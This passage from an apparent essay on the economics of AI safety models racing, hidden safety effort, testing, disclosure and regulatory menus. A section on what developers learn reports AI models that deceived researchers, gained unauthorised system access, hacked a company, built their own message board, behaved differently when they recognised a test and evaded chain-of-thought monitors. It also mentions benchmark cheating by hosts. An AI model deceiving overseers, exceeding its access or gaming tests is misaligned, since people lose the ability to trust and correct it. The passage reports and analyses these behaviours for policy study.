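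Substitution certainly happens, at least among resellers. There is much less evidence about developers that host their own models, and it would be hard to collect. An auditor can compare a reseller's answers with the developer's, but when the developer is the only source of a model, no one outside has a trusted copy for comparison, and a test can at most show that the service has changed. These tests also check only which model is being served, so they don't measure its safety.

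Hosts also work to stop people from misusing their models, for example by filtering requests for help with weapons. If a host cut back on this work, customers might never complain. Ordinary customers might even prefer it, since weaker filters block fewer harmless requests and the harm would fall on the victims of misuse. Outsiders can test the filters by trying to get past them, but they can't see how many staff follow up on suspicious accounts.

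### Rewarding the safety work that customers can measure

Some safety work leaves visible traces, such as a good score on a public test. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main result explains how rewarding developers only for that work can lead them to neglect the safety work that customers cannot observe.

One example is the debate about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else that standardised tests don't measure. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more pieces of lower quality, or mistreat the machines.

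Suppose a worker divides his time between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and that an hour of either is equally tiring. Let t₁ and t₂ be the hours spent on each, with a reward of α for every hour of the measured task. The worker then chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns the worker α more and takes no extra effort, so the worker spends no time on the unmeasured task. If the employer needs both tasks done, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even when one task is easy to measure and the worker responds strongly to pay.

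In the running example, suppose a developer already spends the 10 on safety because its founders insist on it. Half goes to work that improves scores on a public safety test and lowers the chance of serious failure by 2 percentage points. The other half goes to investigating odd behaviour that no test covers, which lowers it by 6 points. The model is sound, with a 2% chance of failure. Customers then start paying more for high scores, so the developer spends the whole 10 on raising them. Because the easy improvements come first, the second 5 lowers the chance of failure by only 1 more point. The chance of failure is now 7%, and the customer's expected loss rises from 4 to 14 even though the test scores improve.

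This argument depends on the developer doing some safety work without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker on a fixed wage will still put in some effort. A developer like the one in the fixed-price calculation does nothing unless it is paid to, so it has no unmeasured work to neglect, and rewarding test scores would at least get it to do something. Test-based rewards are therefore most dangerous when used with the most conscientious developers, because they have the most unrewarded work to neglect.

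Rewards can also encourage outright cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. A host that uses the genuine model only for benchmark questions cheats in much the same way.

Safety work as a whole also competes with other work. Customers can easily see whether a model is more capable or came out sooner, and they pay for both. Strong rewards for capability and speed lead developers to put less effort into safety if it needs the same engineers and computers, even when nobody has set a safety target.

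Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways around the problem that don't require measuring the neglected task. An employer can limit the competing activity, as when a company restricts its staff's private business during working hours. For AI, a minimum testing period before release would reduce the reward for rushing. An employer can also put the tasks that are hard to measure into separate jobs with weaker incentives. A developer could pay its safety testers a fixed salary, with no bonus for releasing a model on time.

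### Racing, which visible effort would not stop

Developers may also do too little safety work because they are racing each other, even when customers can see how much they do. In the running example, a developer whose safety work is visible would normally do it, because a sound model can earn it 6 more than a flawed one. But if the work delays the release, and the delay costs the developer more than 6 per customer in lost business, it will skip the work.

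Anthropic says it changed its policy because rivals would overtake it if it paused alone. That argument would apply equally if customers could watch every test. OpenAI's shorter testing seems to involve both hidden effort and competition, since customers couldn't see the change but the newspaper's sources attributed it to competitive pressure.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. Splitting the same total resources among more companies leads them to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

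Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet. According to Dziuda in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Extra resources can lower the risk when there are few companies, because each may spend more on safety as well as on speed, but they add to the danger when there are many.

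In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two companies that each decide whether to release a new AI system immediately or test it first. If a company releases an unsafe system, the system causes a catastrophe, and the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A company that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters later.

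Some invented figures show how this can go wrong. Suppose that a safe system earns 100 per period for a company that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its company 500. Each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Because the two companies use similar methods, both systems are safe 72% of the time, and there is an 8% chance that only the first company's is safe and the same for the second. Testing always finds the truth, both periods count equally, and a company that goes first keeps 80% of the market. Each company's expected profit is then:

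| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 44 | 22.4 |
| Release now | 45.6 | 34 |

Releasing an untested system loses a company 20 on average in the first period, or 10 if both companies release and share the market. But releasing immediately, whether alone or alongside the rival, is worth 21.6 later, because it adds 30 percentage points of market share in the 72% of cases where both systems are safe. So each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Each ends up with 34, but would have had 44 if both had tested.

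Whether the companies test depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. If the first company kept only 60% of the market, both would test. At 70%, each would test if it expected the other to test, and release if it expected the other to release. Choi and colleagues call this case a race driven by "fear of missing out".

In this model, competing companies can also release their systems later than would be best for the two companies jointly. If testing is unreliable and the systems are very similar, each company may prefer to let the other release first and learn from what happens. Competition makes developers rush in this model only if releasing first brings a strong advantage.

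Some experimental evidence suggests that people cut corners when their rivals can see them do it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. The participants were playing a simple game, not running AI companies, but the experiment supports the idea that lagging developers are the most tempted to skip safety work.

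Hidden information can still make a race between companies worse when it is hidden from rivals instead of customers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can commit to moving slowly and its rivals can believe it, they should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when each can hide how capable its systems have become.

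## When the developer does not know the model's type either

Adverse selection needs a seller who knows more than the buyer, but AI developers could be in any of three situations. They may know their model's type while customers don't, as in the lemons argument. They may be as uninformed as customers because no existing test would reveal the type. Or they could find out by testing but choose not to. This last case would be a problem of hidden effort, since customers can't observe a skipped test any better than other skipped safety work.

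### What developers learn before release

Developers learn things from private tests that customers could not find out themselves. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed the decision and gave safety as the reason. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model disregarded instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. It was also likely to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so a customer who compared the two on capability alone would probably have preferred it.

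In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment test that can block a model even from use inside the company. It also monitors the full record of what the model does internally, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), but customers see neither the test nor this record.

Adverse selection requires this kind of private knowledge, but OpenAI used it to withdraw a flawed model, whereas in a lemons market the sound products disappear. If developers always did this, customers could treat a release as favorable evidence about the model. They still couldn't tell how strict the developer's standard was, or how narrowly the released models had met it.

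### What developers discover late

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

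Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks. Anthropic's checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". None had included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

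Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour and described them in the documents it publishes with its models, so customers who read those had some of the same information. It also thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But Anthropic was best placed to examine these models, and it still underestimated the flaw before release and again in its first account of the incidents.

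Other developers have had similar surprises. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that researchers only later discovered that agents had built their own message board. The British government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests. In August, after testing a forthcoming model, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That statement concerns the model's capabilities rather than its dispositions, but it shows that a developer may remain unsure about its own model even after testing it.

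One reason tests miss flaws is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises it is being tested. It may then behave differently than it would in use. When Anthropic re-created the most serious incident in a simulation, two newer models sometimes took harmful actions, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. The experiment therefore doesn't show what they would do if they thought it was real. Conversely, a model may behave well only because it recognises the test.

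A safer model can also be harder to examine, so customers may get a sounder model that the developer knows less about. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model is more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect safety restrictions, but that its chain of thought is less useful for monitoring. The model can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions.

Suppose that half of all models are sound, and that a developer's test passes every sound model. It also passes 60% of flawed models, because they behave better when they recognise the test. Of a hundred models, 80 pass, and 30 of those are flawed. A developer whose model passes can honestly publish the result and still face a 37.5% chance that the model is flawed. A customer who reads the result knows as much as the developer does. Neither a certificate nor a warranty can convey knowledge that the developer doesn't have,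 so learning more requires a better test.

Developers could have avoided some of this ignorance. Anthropic has since added tests for the situations it missed, and it could have run them earlier if it had thought of them. But it describes designing alignment tests that represent real use as an open research problem, and customers could not have paid it to run a test that nobody had devised.

### How safety work determines type

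Some evidence suggests that early safety work shapes a model's type. Anthropic found that more alignment training made a model less prone to explaining away inconvenient evidence. In a re-creation of the faulty security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain some of its recent models' general improvement, although it couldn't find a single root cause of the flaw. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it secured its systems and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds.

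Suppose we add luck to the running example, so that spending 10 on safety work raises the chance of getting a sound model from 10% to 90%. A model is then worth 94.4 to the customer on average if the developer did the work and 81.6 if it didn't. The difference of 12.8 exceeds the 10 spent, so the work is still worth doing. If half of developers do it, half of all models are sound. Nine in ten of the flawed models come from developers that skipped the work, and one in ten come from developers that did the work but had bad luck. A customer who buys one of these models faces a problem of hidden type, but the type usually results from a decision the developer made before training finished.

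Even with no test results, a developer knows whether it skipped the work. If it did, it knows that its model is 90% likely to be flawed, while customers put the chance at 50%. Adverse selection doesn't require the seller to be certain, so it can occur in a weaker form even when no developer has tested its model.

### Whether testing pays

Economists have studied when a seller will choose to learn a product's quality before selling it. In the simplest version of the example, the safety work is already done, half of all models are sound, and developers do not know which ones. Each model costs 78 a year to run, and a test that reveals its type costs 1. Customers pay 96 for a model they know is sound, 80 for one they know is flawed, and 88 for one that is equally likely to be either.

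Suppose the law requires developers to publish any test results they have. Then a developer that publishes nothing can't have tested, so its model sells at 88. Testing would give it an even chance of selling at 96 or 80, which also averages 88, but it would have to pay for the test, so no developer tests.

Now suppose developers may keep their results private. If customers kept paying 88 for models without results, a developer could test, publish a good result and hide a bad one. It would get 96 or 88, an average of 92, and the test would cost 1. Every developer would do this, so only flawed models would lack results, and customers would pay no more than 80 for a model without them. A developer would then lose money by skipping the test, because an untested model would also sell for 80.

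| | Duty to publish results | Silence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an untested model | 88 | 80 |
| Average price after testing | 88 | 88 |
| Cost of the test | 1 | 1 |
| Developer's gain from testing | −1 | 7 |

A duty to publish test results can therefore stop developers from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied tests that cost nothing. If the test in the example were free, a developer with a duty to publish would still gain nothing by testing, while one allowed to stay silent would gain 8.

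More testing isn't always better, though. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers who are allowed to stay silent have too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that requiring them to disclose it is better. In the example, developers end up with an average of 87 if they all test and 88 if none do. The tests change which developer gets which price, but customers still buy the same models and suffer the same failures. Shavell calls such information "mere foreknowledge".

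The result depends on customers not knowing which developers have tested their models. According to *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), a seller avoids costly tests if buyers can see which test it took, but takes them if buyers can't.

Customers' expectations can also determine whether developers test. Suppose the test costs 6 and silence is allowed. If customers expect developers not to test, an untested model sells at 88. Testing would bring 92 − 6 = 86, so developers don't test. If customers expect developers to test, an untested model sells at 80 and testing brings 88 − 6 = 82, so developers test. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. Pavan and Tirole (2022) call this tendency "expectation conformity" in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*.

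In practice, testing may be too expensive for some developers, and those who find flaws can keep quiet and pass as untested. Suppose that testing costs 1 for fifty developers and 20 for another fifty. The first fifty test, and 25 of them publish good results. The other 25 learn that their models are flawed and publish nothing, as do the fifty that haven't tested. Customers can't tell these 75 apart and pay about 85.3 for each model. The models with known flaws sell for 5.3 more than they are worth, and the untested ones for 2.7 less.

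In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) describe the same pattern among firms that differ in the cost of testing. Firms that know of a serious risk benefit from being mistaken for firms that know nothing. But Polinsky and Shavell find that allowing silence can still be better for society than requiring disclosure. More firms test if they can hide bad results, so more good results reach the public, and some people then buy a safe product they would otherwise have avoided. This benefit doesn't arise in the example, where every customer buys anyway. They also find that the choice of rule makes no difference if firms have to pay for all the harm their products do, because customers then don't need the information.

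Sellers who design their own tests also tend to make them too easy. DeMarzo and colleagues expect simple pass-or-fail tests to dominate such markets, with a pass mark so low that products which barely qualify get the same result as the best ones. They find that a regulator could make prices reflect quality better by setting a higher minimum standard.

### Tests that lead to safer models

Testing is worth more if the developer can act on what it finds. Suppose the developer can repair a flawed model for 6 and customers can verify the repair. A developer that tests can then sell its model at 96 whatever the result, but has to pay for a repair half the time. It keeps 96 − 3 − 1 = 92 on average, which is more than the 88 it would get for an untested model, so it tests even if it must publish the result. But if customers can't verify the repair, they won't pay for it, and the developer has no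 reason to make it.

Testing can also reward safety work that the developer did earlier. Suppose again that developers can spend 10 to raise the chance of a sound model from 10% to 90%. If nobody tests, all models sell at the same price, so developers skip the work and the price is 81.6. If silence is allowed and customers treat it as bad news, a developer that does the work and tests can expect 94.4 − 10 − 1 = 83.4. If it tests without doing the work, it can expect 81.6 − 1 = 80.6, and if it doesn't test at all, it gets 80. So every developer does the work and can expect 83.4 instead of the 81.6 it would get if nobody tested. The test is therefore worth its cost here, although it was a waste of money when nothing could change a model's type.

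A duty to publish would not have this effect on its own. If every developer did the work, customers would pay 94.4 for an untested model. Developers would save 1 by not testing, and could then save another 10 by not doing the work, because nothing would reveal that they had skipped it.

If the law requires testing as well as publication, developers can no longer choose to stay ignorant, and doing the safety work once again brings 83.4 instead of 80.6. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate testing, but doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not poisonous smoke. A list of compulsory tests for AI models could easily have a similar gap, since even Anthropic hadn't thought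 of the kind of exercise that went wrong.

*Imperfect Product Testing and Market Size* (1994) finds that an imperfect test sometimes makes adverse selection worse. Suppose there are 100 models, of which 60 are sound and cost their developers 88 a year each to supply. Without a test, customers pay 89.6 per model and all the models stay on sale. A compulsory test then correctly fails 24 of the 40 flawed models but also fails six sound ones. Customers will pay only 83.2 for a failed model, which is less than a sound one costs to supply, so the six sound models that failed leave the market.

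Heavier penalties do not always produce more disclosure either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who owes buyers damages if he is caught hiding what he knew about an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages are higher or when he is more likely to get caught, possibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller has said nothing about it.

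### Developers that already suspect a flaw

A developer that skipped safety work has reason to fear what a test would show. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) considers sellers with such suspicions, such as a homeowner who thinks there may be water under the foundations. If sellers have to disclose what they find, owners of houses that are probably sound hire a surveyor to set themselves apart. Some owners with more reason to worry don't hire one, because better houses help keep up the price they can get. If the main benefit of a survey is the chance to repair damage, it would be better for these more worried owners to be the ones paying for surveys.

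AI developers could behave in the same way. Suppose half of them did the safety work and half skipped it, all have a duty to publish, and repairs are impossible. When untested models sell at 88, the developers that did the work will test, because they can expect 94.4 − 1 = 93.4. Those that skipped it won't, because they could expect only 81.6 − 1 = 80.6. Customers eventually work out who is not testing, and the price of an untested model falls to 81.6, which is still more than the developers that skipped the work could expect if they tested.

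Bar-Gill and Porat also propose a rule under which sellers do not have to disclose what they know until the buyer has signed. Sellers then have less reason to avoid testing than if they had to disclose before the sale, and buyers still get the information in time to take precautions. A company that learned of a model's weakness after signing could, for example, have staff check the model's riskier work. However, the developer in effect loses the right to stay silent before the sale if a customer asks whether it has tested the model and found a flaw, and the law requires a truthful answer.

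### Trial release followed by a decision

A further problem is that the regulator and the developer may disagree about how likely third parties are to be harmed. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator. Neither knows how harmful the product will be, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs.

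Suppose that each serious failure in the running example also costs third parties 300. The regulator thinks the model is equally likely to be sound or flawed, so it expects harm of 18 per customer. Each sale creates a gain of only 10, the price of 88 minus the running cost of 78, so the regulator expects it to do more harm than good. A developer that had to pay for any harm would not release the model if it agreed with the regulator about the odds. But if it is 90% sure the model is sound, it expects to pay only 8.4 per customer, so it releases it.

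The regulator could tax expected harm in advance instead of waiting for the damage. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, however, the right tax depends partly on the developer's beliefs, and a developer that had to report them would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A simple tax per user can still lead to the right final decision, because the regulator can take all the revenue from a harmful product. But it doesn't produce a trial of the right size, because developers with different beliefs would run trials of different sizes under the same tax.

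Guerreiro and colleagues recommend direct control of releases. If the regulator thinks the risk is low enough, it permits a full release. Otherwise, it limits the developer to a trial with a set number of users and uses the results to decide whether to approve the product or have it withdrawn. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. In the example, a one-year trial with a hundred customers has an expected net cost of 800. If the trial shows that the model is sound, each later customer brings a net gain of 12 a year, after allowing for harm to third parties. If it shows that the model is flawed, the regulator stops the release. Before the trial, the expected gain from planning to serve a thousand customers in the following year is 6,000.

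Guerreiro and colleagues stress that the trial is meant to produce information that neither side has yet, not to make developers reveal what they know, as a menu of contracts would. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of such a trial run voluntarily by a developer. They think that making developers pay for actual harm works well where developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree about the risks.

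Their case for trials depends on strong assumptions. They judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy will be too cautious. They also assume that everyone sees the trial's results. In the example, a hundred customers are enough because a flawed model fails in one year out of ten, but a trial of that size would almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in ten thousand years of use. The regulator must also be able to reverse the release, which is hardly possible once a developer has published a model's weights. In that case, the regulator can only permit or forbid the release based on what it already expects.

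## Remedies for hidden type: signals, certificates and menus

To convince customers that its model is sound, a developer has to do something that the developer of a flawed model could not do or would find too expensive. Customers and regulators can also offer developers a choice of terms and infer from each developer's choice whether its model is sound. A third party can also test the model and certify it.

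### Signals and what they cost

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how employers could learn about workers' productivity from their education, even if that education taught nothing useful. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Employers can't tell them apart but can see how much education each has. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y in money and effort, but the more productive ones only y/2.

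Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* costs less productive workers y* and more productive workers y*/2. Less productive workers won't get the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive workers will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so any y* between 1 and 2 separates them. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

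Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are the same size and nobody studies, every worker earns the average of 1.5. If y* is 1.5, the less productive workers earn 1, and the more productive ones earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, leaving them with 1.25.

In the running example, customers pay 96 for a model they believe is sound and 80 for one they believe is flawed, so a flawed model's developer gains 16 by passing it off as sound. If all the safety costs recur, a sound model's developer gains only 8 by proving that its model is sound, because it would otherwise leave the market. A signal works if it costs the flawed model's developer more than 16 and the sound model's developer less than 8. If it cost both developers 10, only the flawed model's developer would have a reason to send it.

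Published safety policies fail this test because a careless developer could copy a careful rival's policy in an afternoon. Having a policy will also soon not distinguish one developer from another. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* notes that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to publish a safety framework. A policy could still separate developers if it committed them to publishing the results of particular tests, but customers would then be learning from the results rather than from the policy.

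A commitment to pause could pass the test in principle. Suppose a developer with a hundred customers promises to stop selling its model if at least six of them have a serious failure in the same year. As calculated earlier, that happens to about 2% of sound models and 94% of flawed ones. If stopping costs the developer 20 per customer, the promise costs an expected 0.4 per customer for a sound model and 18.8 for a flawed one, so only the developer of a sound model would make it.

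Real commitments have depended on the developer's own assessment of its models, which can reverse the result. A developer that searches thoroughly for dangers will find more reasons to pause than one that barely searches, so a promise to pause burdens the careful developer more. Developers can also rewrite their promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so a careless developer risks little by making one.

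Delaying a release seems more convincing because the developer gives up income, though the developer of a flawed model might still profit by copying the delay. Suppose a developer has no costs while it waits. Over a full year, a flawed model would earn 18 if sold as sound and 2 if sold honestly, so its developer would copy any delay shorter than eight-ninths of the year. The developer of a sound model that waited that long would earn about 0.9, compared with 1.6 if 60% of models were sound and all sold immediately at the same price. The signal therefore leaves both types worse off, as in Spence's example. If developers pay for safety before launch, waiting costs both types the same amount, so no delay can separate them.

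Customers may learn something from a delayed release if outsiders test the model during the delay. Cancelling a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is harder to copy than a policy document because the developer gives up a product it could have sold. But customers still learn little from a cancellation about the models that do go on sale.

Spence's theory also assumes that employers soon find out how productive their workers are, and so learn whether education predicted it. Customers of an AI model take much longer to learn whether a signal of its safety was accurate, because even flawed models usually go a year without a serious failure. On the other hand, the job seekers in Spence's theory look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, while a few AI developers release models several times a year and have a reputation to lose.

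### Why silence should count as bad news

Costly signals may be unnecessary if developers can publish evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981) argued that sellers would then reveal their quality voluntarily.

If five models are worth 96, 92, 88, 84 and 80 to customers and no developer publishes its results, each model sells for the average, 88. The developers of the two best models can do better by publishing, which starts a process economists call unravelling. The three models left are worth 84 on average, so the developer of the one worth 88 publishes too. The last two are then worth 82 on average, so the developer of the one worth 84 also publishes. Only the developer of the worst model has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can infer from its silence that its model is worth 80.

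As Dye points out, the argument holds only if fraud laws are strong enough to keep sellers truthful and better sellers can make true statements that worse ones can't. Such laws may stop an AI developer from inventing a test score, but the developer can still choose which scores to publish. The laws also don't help if a flawed model passes the same test as a sound one, since both results are true.

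Disclosure must also be free, or nearly so, for unravelling to be complete. A detailed account of how a model fails may help attackers, and an account of how the developer fixed it may help competitors. Suppose that publishing therefore costs each of the five developers 5. The developers of the two best models still publish, but the other three do not. Their models sell for 84 each, and the developer of the one worth 88 would spend 5 on publishing to gain 4. Customers can then no longer assume that a developer who stays silent has the worst model.

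Asseyer and Weksler note in *Certification Design with Common Values* that unravelling also depends on every seller being informed. Otherwise, sellers with bad news can pass as uninformed, like the developers in the previous section that found flaws and passed as untested. AI developers can also give other innocent explanations for silence, as OpenAI did when it published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1.

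Finally, customers have to be suspicious of silence. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin in which one player could reveal private information to another or stay silent. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but the others were not suspicious enough of those who stayed silent. How much players withheld was strongly related to their beliefs about the other side. Business customers who buy AI models may be more suspicious than experimental subjects. But if they paid even 84 for a model without published results, the developer of a flawed one would earn 4 more by staying silent than by admitting the flaw.

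### Menus that sort developers

In screening, the side without the information moves first. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied insurers who can't tell careful customers from accident-prone ones. An insurer can offer full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low rate. Accident-prone customers choose full cover because, with partial cover, they would be more likely to have to pay part of a loss themselves. Careful customers choose partial cover for the low rate.

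The gap in cover between the two policies may have to be large. Suppose two people each have 400 and could lose 200, one with a 2% chance and the other with a 10% chance. Suppose also that their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth, a standard way to represent moderate dislike of risk. Full cover at a fair price costs the riskier person 20. The insurer can offer the safer person cover for only about 45 of the 200 at the low rate, because the riskier person would also choose that policy if it covered more. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that the presence of riskier customers makes safer ones worse off without making the riskier ones better off.

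They also find that a single policy for everyone can't last in a competitive market, because a rival can always attract the safer customers with slightly less cover at a lower rate. If there are few risky customers, even the pair of policies may not last, and the market then has no stable outcome. This would be less of a problem for an AI regulator, because no rival regulator can undercut its menu, at least within one country.

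The Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed such a menu for AI companies in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (March 2026). He argues that regulators can't observe a company's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that companies take advantage of this. In his view, uniform rules produce paperwork without revealing which companies are risky, and can do harm. He says some companies he works with have given up hiring algorithms that chose more fairly than people, because the legal exposure wasn't worth it.

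Fryer would let each company choose between two tracks. On the first, it opens itself fully to a certified auditor and gets lighter rules in return. On the second, it can keep its secrets but is strictly liable for harm, so it pays whether or not it was careless, with penalties set to match the real cost to society. An audit does little harm to a safe company but would ruin one that is hiding something, so risky companies should choose liability.

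With the figures from the running example, liability for a loss of 200 has an expected cost of 4 for a sound model and 20 for a flawed one. Suppose the audit track lifts all liability but costs 2, plus a fine of 50 if the auditor reports a flaw. The auditor wrongly reports a flaw in 2% of sound models, so the audit track has an expected cost of 2 + 1 = 3 for a sound model's developer, who therefore chooses it. If the auditor catches a share p of flawed models, the expected cost for a flawed model's developer is 2 + 50p. This developer chooses liability only if that cost is more than 20, which requires p to be above 36%.

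| Expected cost to the developer | Sound model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 4 | 20 |
| Audit that catches 30% of flawed models | 3 | 17 |
| Audit that catches 40% of flawed models | 3 | 22 |

If the audit catches only 30% of flawed models, every developer chooses it, and the menu frees developers of flawed models from liability. A larger fine would help, but developers of sound models would also pay it after false alarms. At a fine of 100, the developer of a sound model would be indifferent between the two tracks, and the auditor would still have to catch more than 18% of flawed models. With these costs, no fine can separate the types unless the auditor is more than nine times as likely to report a flaw in a flawed model as in a sound one. If the false alarm rate were 5%, the auditor would have to catch more than 45% of flawed models.

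These figures exclude the price, which depends on who receives the damages. If customers receive them, they will pay up to 100 for any model on the liability track, because they are compensated for any losses. The developer of a sound model would then earn 100 − 88 − 4 = 8 on that track but only 96 − 88 − 3 = 5 on the audit track, so it would choose liability and the menu would fail.

Suppose instead that third parties lose another 200 from each failure and receive the damages, and that customers can see which track a developer chose. A sound model's developer earns 5 with the audit. A flawed model's developer would lose 18 on the liability track, because customers would pay only 80. It therefore leaves the market if the audit catches more than 32% of flawed models, which makes posing as sound unprofitable. Society is better off without the flawed model, which creates a gain of 2 for the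 developer and its customers but an expected loss of 20 for third parties. So Fryer's menu is more useful for protecting third parties than for protecting customers.

Fryer concedes that the problem gets harder when companies also have hidden actions. In the example, a developer on the liability track would save 10 by stopping its safety work but expect to pay 16 more in damages, so it continues the work. A developer that has passed its audit would save the same 10 and pay nothing in damages. The menu therefore identifies the sound models but removes their developers' reason to keep them sound, unless the auditor checks them again.

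Fryer also notes that some companies, such as start-ups still learning about their own systems, don't know their type. If the audit catches 40% of flawed models, such a company will choose the audit if it thinks its model is at least two-thirds likely to be sound. The regulator then learns how confident the company is, which is useful only if confident companies tend to be right.

### Tests that put off applicants with bad products

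Statisticians have studied a similar problem in the approval of new drugs. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, assume that a drug company knows whether its drug works and the regulator does not. A trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 80% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't.

If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company with a useless drug would expect to lose $5 million by running the trial, so only companies with good drugs run it. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company would expect to gain $40 million, so it runs the trial too. In that case, with twenty useless drugs for every good one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless. The trial is equally accurate in both cases, but the higher profit makes it worthwhile to gamble on a false positive.

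To keep out applicants who know that their product is bad, the regulator must make sure that

chance of approving a bad product × profit from approval ≤ cost of applying

Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who has no idea how many bad products there are, and wants to guard against the worst case, should offer only contracts that meet this condition. They apply the condition to a simplified version of American drug rules, assuming trials cost $50 million in total and an approved drug earns $10 billion. A company with a placebo would expect to lose $44 million if it had to succeed in two trials, but to gain $444 million under the loosest version of accelerated approval.

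AI certification could attract bad applicants in the same way. Suppose a developer has a hundred customers, so that passing off a flawed model as sound is worth 1,600 a year. A test that costs 10 would deter developers of flawed models only if fewer than about 0.6% of those models passed. The test in the previous section passed 60% of them, so a regulator would have to charge more than 960 to keep them out. But a sound model's developer gains only 800 by passing, so any fee high enough to deter developers of flawed models would also deter developers of sound ones.

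Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, drop the assumption that applicants know the quality of their products. Each applicant has only a private belief about how likely its product is to work, and might not report it truthfully. The regulator offers a menu of tests, each with its own pass mark, fee and reward, and applicants reveal their beliefs by which test they choose.

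Suppose that approval is worth 16 to a developer, and the regulator offers these two tests:

| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sound models that pass | 50% | 90% |
| Share of flawed models that pass | 5% | 20% |
| Fee | 2 | 7 |
| Expected gain if the developer is 90% sure its model is sound | 5.3 | 6.3 |
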